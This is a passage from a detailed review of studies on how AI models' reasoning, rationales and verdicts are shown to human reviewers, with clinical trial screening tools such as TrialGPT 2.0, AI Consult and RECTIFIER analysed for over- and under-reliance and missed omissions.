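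Most participants made their decisions in a single session, and none of the studies followed readers for months as they learned which of a model's claims to doubt. The radiologists had no time limit and no deadline from a trial sponsor. In the nurse study, people who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next, but this may only mean that some people give higher ratings than others.

These experiments also didn't test the task itself. Participants, most of them physicians, worked alone to diagnose diseases, estimate risks or judge recommendations. In a hospital, when a coordinator mistakenly records "met", the investigator still has to review it, and may catch the mistake or assume that the coordinator has already checked.

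## Experiments on how reasoning is laid out

Four recent experiments tested how people judge a model's reasoning when its layout, wording or completeness changes. The participants were people from university classes, volunteers from a university mailing list and online workers. None of the experiments used clinical reviewers, and the reasoning was about school mathematics, logic puzzles, entrance-exam questions and moral dilemmas.

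The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for coordinators, who know their subject better and have a patient's record to search. General reading habits, such as noticing a wrong fact more easily than a missing one, are more likely to carry over. In the radiology study, GPT-4's accuracy changed along with the format of its advice. Lim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling how many of the answers were right, so differences between layouts in their experiments have more to do with presentation.

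### Six layouts for the same problem

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research with six different prompts, each of which produces a different layout. They kept only the 27 problems, out of 140, for which all six answers were right. The kidney criterion from the invented diabetes trial can illustrate the layouts:

| Layout | How it might treat the kidney criterion |
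|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Not enough information." |
| Step by step | "The limit is 45. January was 52. March was 43, in hospital. There is no later value, so the record does not settle it." |
| Majority vote | The same kind of steps, with a note that four of five attempts agreed |
| Plan, then solution | "Find the results, check their dates, compare them with 45", followed by the steps |
| Subproblems | "Which results are recent enough? Which one counts? Is it at least 45?", each with its own answer |
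| Template | A general method for comparing a test result with a limit, then the patient's numbers |

Fifty people each checked one problem for mistakes in all six layouts, which appeared in random order. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the versions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants picked the faulty step or answered that there was no error or that they couldn't tell. At the end, they chose the layout they preferred overall.

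| Layout | Preferred overall (of 50) | Found the faulty step | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Step by step | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Subproblems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |

The other five participants saw no difference. The results do not show separately how often readers noticed that something was wrong, so a reader who sensed a mistake but identified the wrong step counts as having missed it.

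Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but are better at checking simple step-by-step text. The preference is less well supported than the checking result, because plans beat step-by-step text by two votes and subproblems tied with it. Step-by-step text also got the most votes (16) for making errors easy to detect, so participants were fairly good judges of what helped them.

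The false-alarm rates are based on very few mistakes, consistent with two in 26 readings for step-by-step text and five in 26 for plans. The difference in finding the faulty step, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Two features of the design make even that gap hard to interpret. Each participant saw the same problem six times, so they could find an error by noticing that one version disagreed with the others. A coordinator gets only one report and cannot make that comparison. The layouts also did not all contain the same errors. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template versions, because they could not edit the other layouts cleanly.

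A trial report with criterion-level assessments is closest to the subproblem layout, because each criterion is a small question with its own answer. These figures give no strong reason to abandon that layout. Readers located 90.5% of the errors, and a coordinator can check a false alarm against the chart in a few minutes, while a missed error can keep a patient out of a trial. Within each criterion, the model could write its rationale as plain steps that give the limit, the result and the comparison, without announcing a plan first.

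Participants also had trouble agreeing on which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the layout, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A report should therefore probably show readers which criterion decided the headline, as VERDICT's pivotal conditions would.

### Five ways to present an answer readers cannot check

Palod and colleagues studied what happens when people depend entirely on the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

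Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- One group saw **no explanation**, only the question and the answer.
- Another saw the **raw trace** that DeepSeek-R1 had produced.
- A third saw a **summary** of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
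- A fourth saw a **one-sided justification**. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
- The last group saw **arguments for and against** the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3.

The false acceptance rate follows from two other published figures. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of two shares, the right answers that people accepted (the recall) and the wrong answers that they rejected. Rearranging gives:

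false acceptance rate = 100 − 2 × accuracy + recall

For the raw trace, accuracy was 60.4% and recall was 76.0%, so the rate is 100 − (2 × 60.4) + 76.0, or 55.2%. Palod and colleagues also publish this rate, which they call "misjudgment". The published and calculated figures differ by about a percentage point, presumably because the tables cover slightly different sets of responses.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, as published | Wrong answers accepted, as calculated |
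|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

### Do traces create false trust?

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest without an explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the raw trace and 43.9% for the one-sided justification. These figures do not support their claim that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They attribute the high rate without an explanation to participants' limited knowledge, but people in every group had limited knowledge.

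The false acceptance rate doesn't support the claim about traces either. Compared with no explanation, the raw trace lowered the rate by 0.2 percentage points in the published figures and raised it by 1.9 in the calculated ones. The share of right answers that people accepted was about 15 points higher with the trace. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the trace made people somewhat better at judging answers, although their accuracy of 60.4% was not far above guessing.

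The one-sided justification is a better example of persuasion. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by four or five. The evidence is still weak, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. A difference between two groups therefore has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and more because each person made four of those judgements. The paper's results include no significance tests. Detecting a seven-point difference reliably would take around 750 judgements of wrong answers in each group.

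The same caution applies to the arguments for and against, which did best on the false acceptance rate. They improved both figures by about seven points, but that is well within the margin of error. They also gave people up to twice as much to read as the one-sided justification did.

When a model writes the rationale in a clinical report after the status, without having reasoned beforehand, the rationale resembles the one-sided justification. This is another reason to put the rationale before the status in the JSON, though this experiment did not compare field orders.

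Readers liked the one-sided justification best. They found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace, even though a different model had written the justification afterwards. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call its explanation helpful, so these results don't prove that a helpful-looking trace misleads people. Still, a hospital that asked coordinators only which format helped them could choose the most persuasive one by mistake.

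The results also varied with how well people knew the problem. Those who could not solve it were right 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 56.7% of the time with arguments on both sides. People who thought they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. These subgroups were small, so the drop may be due to chance, but it seems plausible that an argument against a clear answer mostly adds doubt. If so, arguments on both sides of a trial report would be better suited to a judgement about mild heart disease than to a check of the patient's age.

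### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted omissions as well as more visible errors. They recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw one picture of an everyday situation, a short description, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

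The reasoning was either sound or contained one of three kinds of error. The invented kidney case shows what each would look like in a clinical report:

| Error | What the researchers did | Clinical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Removed an important step and smoothed over the gap | Leaving out the March eGFR of 43 |
| Contradiction | Rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one | Giving the result as 43, then calling it above 45 |
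| Hallucination | Added a plausible detail that was not in the picture or text | Mentioning an April result that does not exist |

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the people who had labelled the scenario.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, incorrect verdict |
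|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Omissions were the hardest to notice under both kinds of verdict. Park and colleagues also counted how often someone missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. When the verdict was correct, this happened in 42% of omission cases, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for hallucinations.

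Those figures come from an appendix and are inconsistent with the main text, which combines correct and incorrect verdicts and gives 27.5%, 14.5% and 13.0%. The appendix gives 35% for omissions with an incorrect verdict, so the combined figure for omissions should be between 35% and 42%, but the main text gives 27.5%. Either one set is wrong or the two measure slightly different things. Omissions are clearly worst in both, by a factor of about two in the main text and about four in the appendix.

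Some of the unreported omissions were probably harmless. The researchers acknowledge that a participant may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. If the verdict was right, agreeing with it was not a mistake. The result in the right-hand column of the table is more worrying for a hospital, because about half of the participants failed to report an omission even when the verdict was wrong.

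People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was incorrect, including supposed errors in sound reasoning. They may have checked more carefully because they disagreed, or treated the disagreement itself as a sign of a mistake. Park and colleagues note that their data do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

Wording also mattered a little. GPT-4 rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone without changing its content. Participants detected 50.4% of the errors in hedged text, 47.0% in neutral text and 40.5% in confident text. Their trust hardly differed between the three tones. A hospital could, at no expense, tell its model to leave words like "clearly" and "definitely" out of rationales.

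### Why an omission is harder to catch in a report

Readers can notice a contradiction or an invented fact more easily than an omission. A coordinator may see that 43 is not above 45, or look for the April result and fail to find it. But if the March result is left out, every remaining sentence can be true and consistent, so the coordinator has no reason to look for it.

A summary-first layout probably makes this worse, because the reader sees a definite status before any evidence and then finds tidy reasons that agree with it. The renderer prints whatever criteria are in the JSON under the same headings and in the same style, so a report with 59 criteria looks as complete as one with 60. Judging by the eye-tracking study of hospital doctors, many readers will not read as far as the criteria.

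Park and colleagues' participants also had an easier task than a coordinator does. They could compare one short argument with one picture, yet most still missed the omission when the verdict was correct.

Omissions are common in ordinary model output as well. When the researchers examined unedited reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, omissions were the most frequent type of error. A second model could check for them, but how well it does depends heavily on its instructions:

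| Instructions to the checking model | Omissions detected | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for these three types of error, with definitions | 79% | 20% |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% |

Defining the errors more than doubled detection without increasing false alarms. The last prompt caught a few more omissions but flagged half of the sound reasoning. The Kentucky system produces about 113 reports per patient that it does not label "Not Eligible". A 50% false-alarm rate could mean more than 50 needless warnings per patient, and coordinators would soon learn to ignore them. These rates come from moral scenarios, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

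### Showing a trace in layers

A layered display might let readers see a short summary without losing the detail. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that divides a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four phases, from defining the problem to the final answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns the steps to phases and writes a one-sentence summary of each. Readers can click a summary to see smaller stages, and click again to see the original text. One version displays the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another arranges them along a timeline.

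Eighteen volunteers, most of them from computer science and engineering, used both visual displays and the raw text, with a different problem each time. Eleven preferred the blocks, six the timeline and one the raw text.

| Measure (median unless stated) | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mental and physical workload (0–100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
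| Correctly judged whether the answer was right (number of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The displays made the trace easier to understand and less tiring to read, although only the blocks reduced workload significantly. Participants were no faster with the displays than with the raw text, and no better at judging the answer. Nearly everyone judged correctly anyway because the problems were easy, so this test could hardly have shown an improvement in accuracy.

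Readers estimated what share of the trace the model had spent checking its work. Their typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points with raw text to 0.3 with the displays. This was one of the largest gains, but it was almost guaranteed because the displays printed the share on the screen. The figure still surprised some participants, who had not realised how much the model went back over its work. In one trace, 88.3% of the steps were refinement and checking.

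In a layered clinical report, a coordinator who doubts the status of the kidney criterion could open the part of the trace where the model evaluated the March result. But another model writes the summaries, and it can leave things out too. If its sentence summarizing a phase doesn't mention the March result, the reader has no particular reason to open that phase.

### The order of verdict and reasons

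None of these four experiments compared showing the verdict before the reasons with showing the same reasons first. Felder and colleagues come closest, since their displays start with summaries, but every version kept the model's final answer in a panel at the bottom of the screen. The Chengdu study always showed physicians the diagnoses before the reasoning.

A summary-first report gives the answer before the reasoning, but two of the other experiments used the reverse order. Palod and colleagues print a sample screen from the trace group with the reasoning above the answer, and Park and colleagues' participants read the reasoning before the verdict. False acceptance rates could be higher in a summary-first report, because a reader who already knows the verdict might check the reasons less critically. They could also be lower, because knowing the verdict may make it easier to notice that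 the reasons don't support it.

A hospital with a JSON-based system could easily test whether the status should appear above or below the criteria by randomly assigning coordinators to one of two renderers that print the same output in different orders. To detect a ten-percentage-point difference in the false acceptance rate, it would need around 400 judgements of wrong assessments in each group, or 20 coordinators per group reviewing about 20 planted errors each, and somewhat more to allow for differences between coordinators. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, since a test with only wrong numbers would make either layout look safer than it is.

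### If the pancreatic report left out a criterion

None of the experiments used a report like Kentucky's, so the following is inference. If the model had skipped the fourth criterion in the pancreatic cancer example, which excludes patients with gross invasion of the stomach or duodenum, the page would show a suitable diagnosis, no problem with biomarkers, and a patient who needs about six more weeks of chemotherapy. The headline would still be "Could Be Eligible in Future", and it would fit the listed criteria better than before, because the criterion that pointed to "Need More Information" would be missing.

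The model would probably leave the request for imaging out of both the next steps and the missing data, since it would have had no reason to include it. The coordinator would lose the only prompt to look for a scan or an endoscopy report, and might reasonably wait the six weeks. If the tumour had already grown into the duodenum, the patient would spend those weeks expecting a trial she could not join. Someone planning her radiotherapy would very likely look at the scans and catch the error, but a forgotten exclusion such as an old bout of pancreatitis might go unnoticed for longer.

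A fixed checklist would deal with this particular error. The earlier renderer printed each criterion that it found in the model's output. A safer one would start from a list that a person has checked against the protocol:

```
for each criterion in protocol_list:
    item = data.criteria.find(criterion.id)
    if item is missing:
        page.warning(criterion.text, "NOT ASSESSED")
    else:
        page.row(criterion.text, item.status)
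        page.small_text(item.reasoning)
```

The report would now include the line "Gross invasion of stomach or duodenum: NOT ASSESSED". Readers are much better at noticing a line like this than an omission. The warning should go directly under the headline, because few people will find it in row 41 of 60. The program should also not print "Eligible Now" while any criterion is missing.

A checklist catches only omissions that somebody can list in advance. It would show that the model had assessed the kidney criterion, but not that the rationale had left out the March result. To make that omission visible, the program would also have to list the patient's laboratory results beside the rationale. If the person who prepared the checklist overlooked an exclusion, every report for that trial would omit it and still look complete.

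A counter-argument section could catch some of what the checklist misses. In a separate call, a model would read the protocol, the record and the proposed status, and list the strongest reasons the status might be wrong. For this patient, a useful entry would be "No scan or endoscopy report was available, so invasion of the duodenum is not ruled out." The second call could find the criterion the checklist missed, although the same model might well miss it again.

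Counter-arguments can be too generic to be useful. Palod and colleagues print one of theirs against an answer that was correct. It lists mistakes somebody could make with that kind of integral, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the answer itself. The clinical version would be "the laboratory value may have been recorded incorrectly", which could be said of any patient and so doesn't help a reviewer assess a particular case. A hospital could require each counter-argument to name a criterion and either cite a passage in the record or state which document is missing, and have the renderer drop any entry that does neither.

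If a hospital could add only one of these features, the checklist seems the better choice. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time and does not rely on the model to detect its own omissions. The counter-arguments would add reading time to every report, so it would make sense to reserve them for criteria that require judgement and patients the system is about to mark as eligible.

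## Evidence from tools used in clinical work

Several hospitals and clinics have tried tools that show staff a model's decisions along with its reasons. Unlike the layout experiments, these studies used reviewers who knew the job, and most used real patients' records. But most of them compared working with the tool to working without it, so any benefit could come from the model's search, its decisions, its reasons or the speed of the software.

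### What a reviewer sees in TrialGPT 2.0

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, a trial-matching system from the US National Institutes of Health. A reviewer enters a clinical summary and about 22 seconds later gets a ranked set of cards, one for each trial. The cards fall into three categories: Highly Recommended, Possible Match and Low Fit. Reviewers can filter and sort them or export them as a PDF.

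A card for the invented kidney patient might read:

```
POSSIBLE MATCH                      Fit 84    Confidence 0.6

Supports eligibility:  type 2 diabetes; eGFR 52 in January
Concerns:              eGFR 43 on 28 March, during a hospital stay
Missing:               any eGFR result since recovery
Rationale:             Suitable trial if kidney function has recovered
```

This layout has a place for the March result, which the invented rationale at the start left out, but the model still has to find the result and put it there.

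The model gives each trial a fit score from 0 to 100, and fixed cut-offs turn the score into the headline category. A score above 90 means Highly Recommended, 80 to 90 means Possible Match, and below 80 means Low Fit. A coordinator can check an eGFR of 43 against the record but has no way to check why the fit score is 84 rather than 91.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to the right facts. They had GPT-5.4 edit patient descriptions to break one requirement at a time, for example by making a required biomarker negative. The fit score fell markedly for all eight kinds of requirement. Deleting information that mattered to the trial lowered the confidence score much more than deleting irrelevant details, a baseline that the earlier deletion studies lacked. However, the tests examined only the scores, not the written reasons, which could still omit whatever changed the score.

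The original TrialGPT judged each criterion separately and then combined the results. Wójcik and colleagues report that it had a criterion-level accuracy of 87.3% and cut screening time by 42.6%, but these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The new version considers all of a trial's criteria together. With the same underlying model, it ranks trials better on public benchmarks, runs about three times as fast and writes 73% fewer tokens per trial.

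However, a card summarises the criteria that seem relevant and may not include a line for every criterion. A checklist like the one proposed for the pancreatic cancer report would then have nothing to compare with the protocol, and the reviewer could not tell from the card that an exclusion criterion had been missed.

### Two clinicians and 900 decisions

Fang and colleagues tested how TrialGPT 2.0 affected reviewers, using 100 referral notes from the National Cancer Institute and a fixed list of nine trials. Two clinicians each judged all 900 patient-trial combinations. One had the system's help for the first 50 patients and the other for the remaining 50, so every combination got one judgement with help and one without.

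The table compares these judgements with the study's reference labels. The last two rows of errors follow from the published totals.

| | With TrialGPT 2.0 | Without it | TrialGPT 2.0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average screening time per patient | 58.4 seconds | 129.8 seconds | – |
| Agreement with the reference | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Low Fit trials labelled Highly Recommended | 1 | 14 | 8 |
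| Highly Recommended trials labelled Low Fit | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Smaller disagreements | 49 | 36 | 88 |

With help, the clinicians worked more than twice as fast as without it and agreed with the reference about as often. Their mistakes changed, however, as they almost never recommended a clearly unsuitable trial but made more of the smaller errors involving the middle category.

The time saving covers only the decisions on the nine trials. It leaves out the time clinicians spent reading about the patient and the time the system took to produce its report. The notes averaged 325 words, so reading them was probably quick. If a hospital chart took 20 minutes to read, saving 71 seconds on the decisions would hardly matter unless the report also shortened the reading.

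With help, the clinicians spent about six and a half seconds on each trial, which is long enough to read a short card but not to check much of it against the record.

The reference labels also depended partly on the judgements under test. An independent clinician labelled all 900 combinations without seeing the system's output. If that label matched the labels both clinicians gave in the experiment, it became the reference; otherwise a fourth clinician decided. A mistake that all three made would therefore count as correct. This procedure probably raised both clinicians' agreement figures, and it makes the comparison with TrialGPT 2.0 alone a little unfair, because the system's labels were not used to set the reference. It does not obviously favour working with help over working without it.

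The totals also set an upper limit on the false acceptance rate, which Fang and colleagues do not report. TrialGPT 2.0's output differed from the reference on 99 combinations, while the answers of clinicians who used it differed on 54. The clinicians must have corrected at least 45 of its errors, so they accepted at most 54 of the 99 (55%). They also corrected at least seven of its eight recommendations of clearly unsuitable trials.

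The clinicians may have done less well with the system's wrongful rejections. The system labelled three Highly Recommended trials as Low Fit, and the clinicians made four such errors with its help. The totals don't show that they corrected any of the three. These numbers are tiny, but reviewers might plausibly look harder for problems with a promising trial than for merits in a poor one.

It's unclear whether the explanations helped the two clinicians catch errors, because neither saw a category without one. They might have done just as well with a bare list of nine labels and their own reading of the notes.

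### A tumour board with two lists of trials

From February to July 2026, Fang and colleagues also followed a tumour board at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, where specialists discuss patients and suggest trials. Staff searched for trials in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 searched separately from the same patient description. The board then looked at both lists and chose its final recommendations.

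Over 27 cases, the board recommended 54 trials. TrialGPT 2.0 alone had found 37 of them, staff alone had found nine, and both had found the other eight. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

The board also chose only 45 of the 339 trials the system had suggested. It considered only 12 of the rest ineligible. The other 282 were trials the patient could apparently have joined but that the board did not prefer, for example because a standard treatment was better or the patient was too frail for an intensive regimen. A report that covers only eligibility would leave a doctor with many trials to sort through.

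These results are good evidence that the system finds trials that busy people miss. It could search a list of 1,871 trials that it updated weekly, which nobody would do by hand for each patient. The results are weaker evidence about its explanations, because the board might have made the same choices from a list of the same trials without explanations. Fang and colleagues do not describe hiding which list a trial came from, and they did not track which patients enrolled.

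In three cases, all the final recommendations came from the usual search alone. Each time, TrialGPT 2.0 had read the criteria more literally than the doctors did:

- It ruled a patient out of a trial for untreated lung cancer because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given that chemotherapy when they mistook the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
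- It rejected a trial that matched the patient's biomarker well, because the protocol allowed no treatment between a particular earlier drug and the trial. The patient had received one.
- It ranked relevant trials low because the patient was frail and had serious illnesses, including advanced dementia. The board still thought the trials worth discussing.

The chemotherapy case shows that checking a rationale's claims can miss a mistake. "The patient has had chemotherapy" is true, and a coordinator could confirm it in the record within seconds, but recognising the mistake requires knowing why the patient had it. In the biomarker case, the system may have been right about the protocol, and the trial's investigators might also have turned the patient away.

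The study found these cases only because people were still searching independently. A hospital that replaced its usual search with TrialGPT 2.0 would miss the same trials, probably without realizing it.

Thirteen reviewers filled in a questionnaire about the system. They rated overall satisfaction 4.54 out of 5, but gave 3.92 for "increased my confidence" and 3.85, the lowest score, for "reduced the time required". The highest score, 4.92, was for "content safety", which asked whether reviewers had seen violent, offensive or otherwise harmful content, so it is not a rating of medical safety.

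The low score for saving time seems inconsistent with the halved decision times. The reviewers may have been considering the whole job, including the reading that the experiment did not time.

### How AI Consult displays its reasons

The largest trial of a tool that shows clinicians a model's reasons took place in Kenya, in general medical care rather than trial screening. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reviews the electronic record while the officer fills it in.

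*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the record so far to GPT-4o each time an officer leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis. The model returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and an action to consider. The colour determines how much of this the officer has to look at.

Korom and colleagues also had doctors rate the notes from a sample of visits. The table shows how often the doctors found a clinically meaningful error, by the last colour the model gave. It includes visits where the software ran in the background without showing the officer anything.

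| Colour | What AI Consult displays | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell that the officer can open or ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours carry information, but a third of the "green" treatment plans still had an error. For a green plan, the officer sees only a tick, with nothing to read or question. Pairs of doctors agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, so some of these errors are debatable. Even so, a green tick, like Kentucky's "Not Eligible" label, is sometimes wrong and gives the reader little reason to look further.

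Penda chose this design after testing others. An early version had no green tick, and officers kept waiting in case an alert was on its way. The model also raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history that officers could not realistically record for everyone. Penda raised the threshold because people start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

The need for speed also limited how much the model could reason. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice that arrives late is hard to act on. GPT-4o does not write a reasoning trace before its answer, so if it fills in the fields in the order Korom and colleagues list them, with the colour first, the rationale cannot influence the colour.

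### The Kenyan trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing more urgent care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

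Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two were in opposite directions probably because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to each group.

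Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The control group may also have been unusually well prepared. Penda's earlier study of AI Consult ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients at largely the same clinics four days later, so some of the control officers had probably been using the tool until a few days before. In the earlier study, officers with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, and they may have retained some of what they learned.

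Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the model's writing rather than the officer's thinking. In the earlier study, AI Consult users made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but doctors again judged the visits from the notes. OpenAI funded that study and took part in the analysis.

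### Good advice that officers did not follow

The experts in the Kenyan trial also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest.

The officers fully followed 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3%, and did not follow 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

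This looks like under-reliance, the failure to use a model's output when it is right. The earlier experiments with clinicians mostly showed over-reliance, but in Kenya a more persuasive rationale might have helped.

The 71.6% is a share of all decisions, because the experts also judged decisions to follow the advice. Officers completely ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they followed it at least partly in 484 or more of the 716 unjustified decisions. Partial use seems to have been the main problem. For example, an officer alerted to an unnecessary antibiotic and a missing test might order the test but still prescribe the antibiotic.

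Officers also cannot always act on appropriate advice when they receive it. Korom and colleagues found that some officers filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Others had already explained a plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An expert reading the notes later faces neither difficulty, so the panel may have been somewhat harsh.

The earlier study shows more about what changes officers' behaviour. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, both for officers with the tool and for officers without it, for whom the software ran invisibly. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts and their reasons made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster, adjusted the thresholds, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell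 to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Officers therefore made much better use of the advice, although Korom and colleagues do not report any change in how the tool presented its reasons. Penda changed too many things at once to show which one mattered. An officer could also clear a red alert by improving the note without improving the care, and telling people their rank gives them a reason to do so. The later trial had no extra incentives, which may be one reason officers often followed the advice only in part.

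The officers' stated opinions were much more favourable. All 36 who answered the earlier study's survey said AI Consult improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial", although 21 others who had the tool did not respond.

For a coordinator, under-reliance could mean repeating the whole chart review regardless of the report, or dismissing a good match after one glance at the concerns. A hospital that measured only the false acceptance rate would miss both, so it should also count the right answers that reviewers reject or leave unused.

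### Randomised studies of trial prescreening

Researchers tested RECTIFIER, a tool developed at Mass General Brigham in Boston, in a randomised trial during live recruitment. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes how they assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for a heart failure trial. In the AI group, the tool read the records, and staff then briefly reviewed the charts it had marked eligible.

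Over the same period, the AI-assisted process identified 458 eligible patients and manual screening identified 284. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in then phoned the eligible patients, and 35 enrolled from the AI group and 19 from the manual group. Finding more patients in the same time is a benefit, and enrolment is a more meaningful outcome than agreement with a reference label. Three of the researchers hold shares in a related company.

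The hospital's account does not mention whether staff saw the tool's reasons or only its verdict. Staff reviewed only the charts marked eligible, so they also had no routine chance to correct a wrongful rejection. That may have been a reasonable trade-off. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) summarises an earlier retrospective test in which RECTIFIER identified 92.3% of eligible patients and staff identified 90.1%. The tool also correctly excluded 93.9% of ineligible patients, compared with 83.6% for staff. If those rates held in practice, the tool missed no more eligible patients than staff would have.

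Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised study that compared staff alone, AI alone and staff working with AI. Staff with AI were the most accurate, followed by staff alone and then AI alone. The AI helped most with complicated criteria such as biomarkers and cancer stage, but did not significantly shorten the chart review. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

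*Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, an article on the website of Massive Bio, which sells trial matching, describes a test in which two research coordinators reviewed 356 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer. The AI "highlighted eligibility cues" for them, and their accuracy was 76.1% with the AI and 71.5% without it. The highlights presumably point the reader to evidence in the chart rather than giving a written argument for a decision. A highlight is quick to check because the source is already on the screen, but it can also draw attention away from the rest of the chart.

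The study found signs that staff relied on the AI both too much and too little. Winship Cancer Institute warns that relying too much on the AI's output could introduce bias. The lead author reports in OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh* that where the AI was right and staff were sceptical, the two together did worse than the AI alone. One team can evidently trust a tool too much on some criteria and too little on others, which an average accuracy figure does not show.

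An earlier randomised cancer study by Guido and colleagues had a different result. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that staff working with AI were as accurate as manual reviewers and much faster. The other cancer study found better accuracy but no significant time saving. How staff used the tool may explain the difference, since a reviewer can spend the time it saves on checking or on the next chart.

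The same article describes a review of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. Teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than the reviewers expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. RECTIFIER's process is a hand-off, but the hand-off also provides much of its speed.

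### Accuracy measured by the people who use the tool

The prescreening tool that Callies and colleagues built at Inato comes closest to a criterion-level report with sources. For each criterion, the user sees a status, a rationale and quotations from the patient's record, and can confirm or correct the status. The company tested it at 30 American research sites, with 485 patients and 36 trials. The reviewers included 11 study coordinators and 12 site directors.

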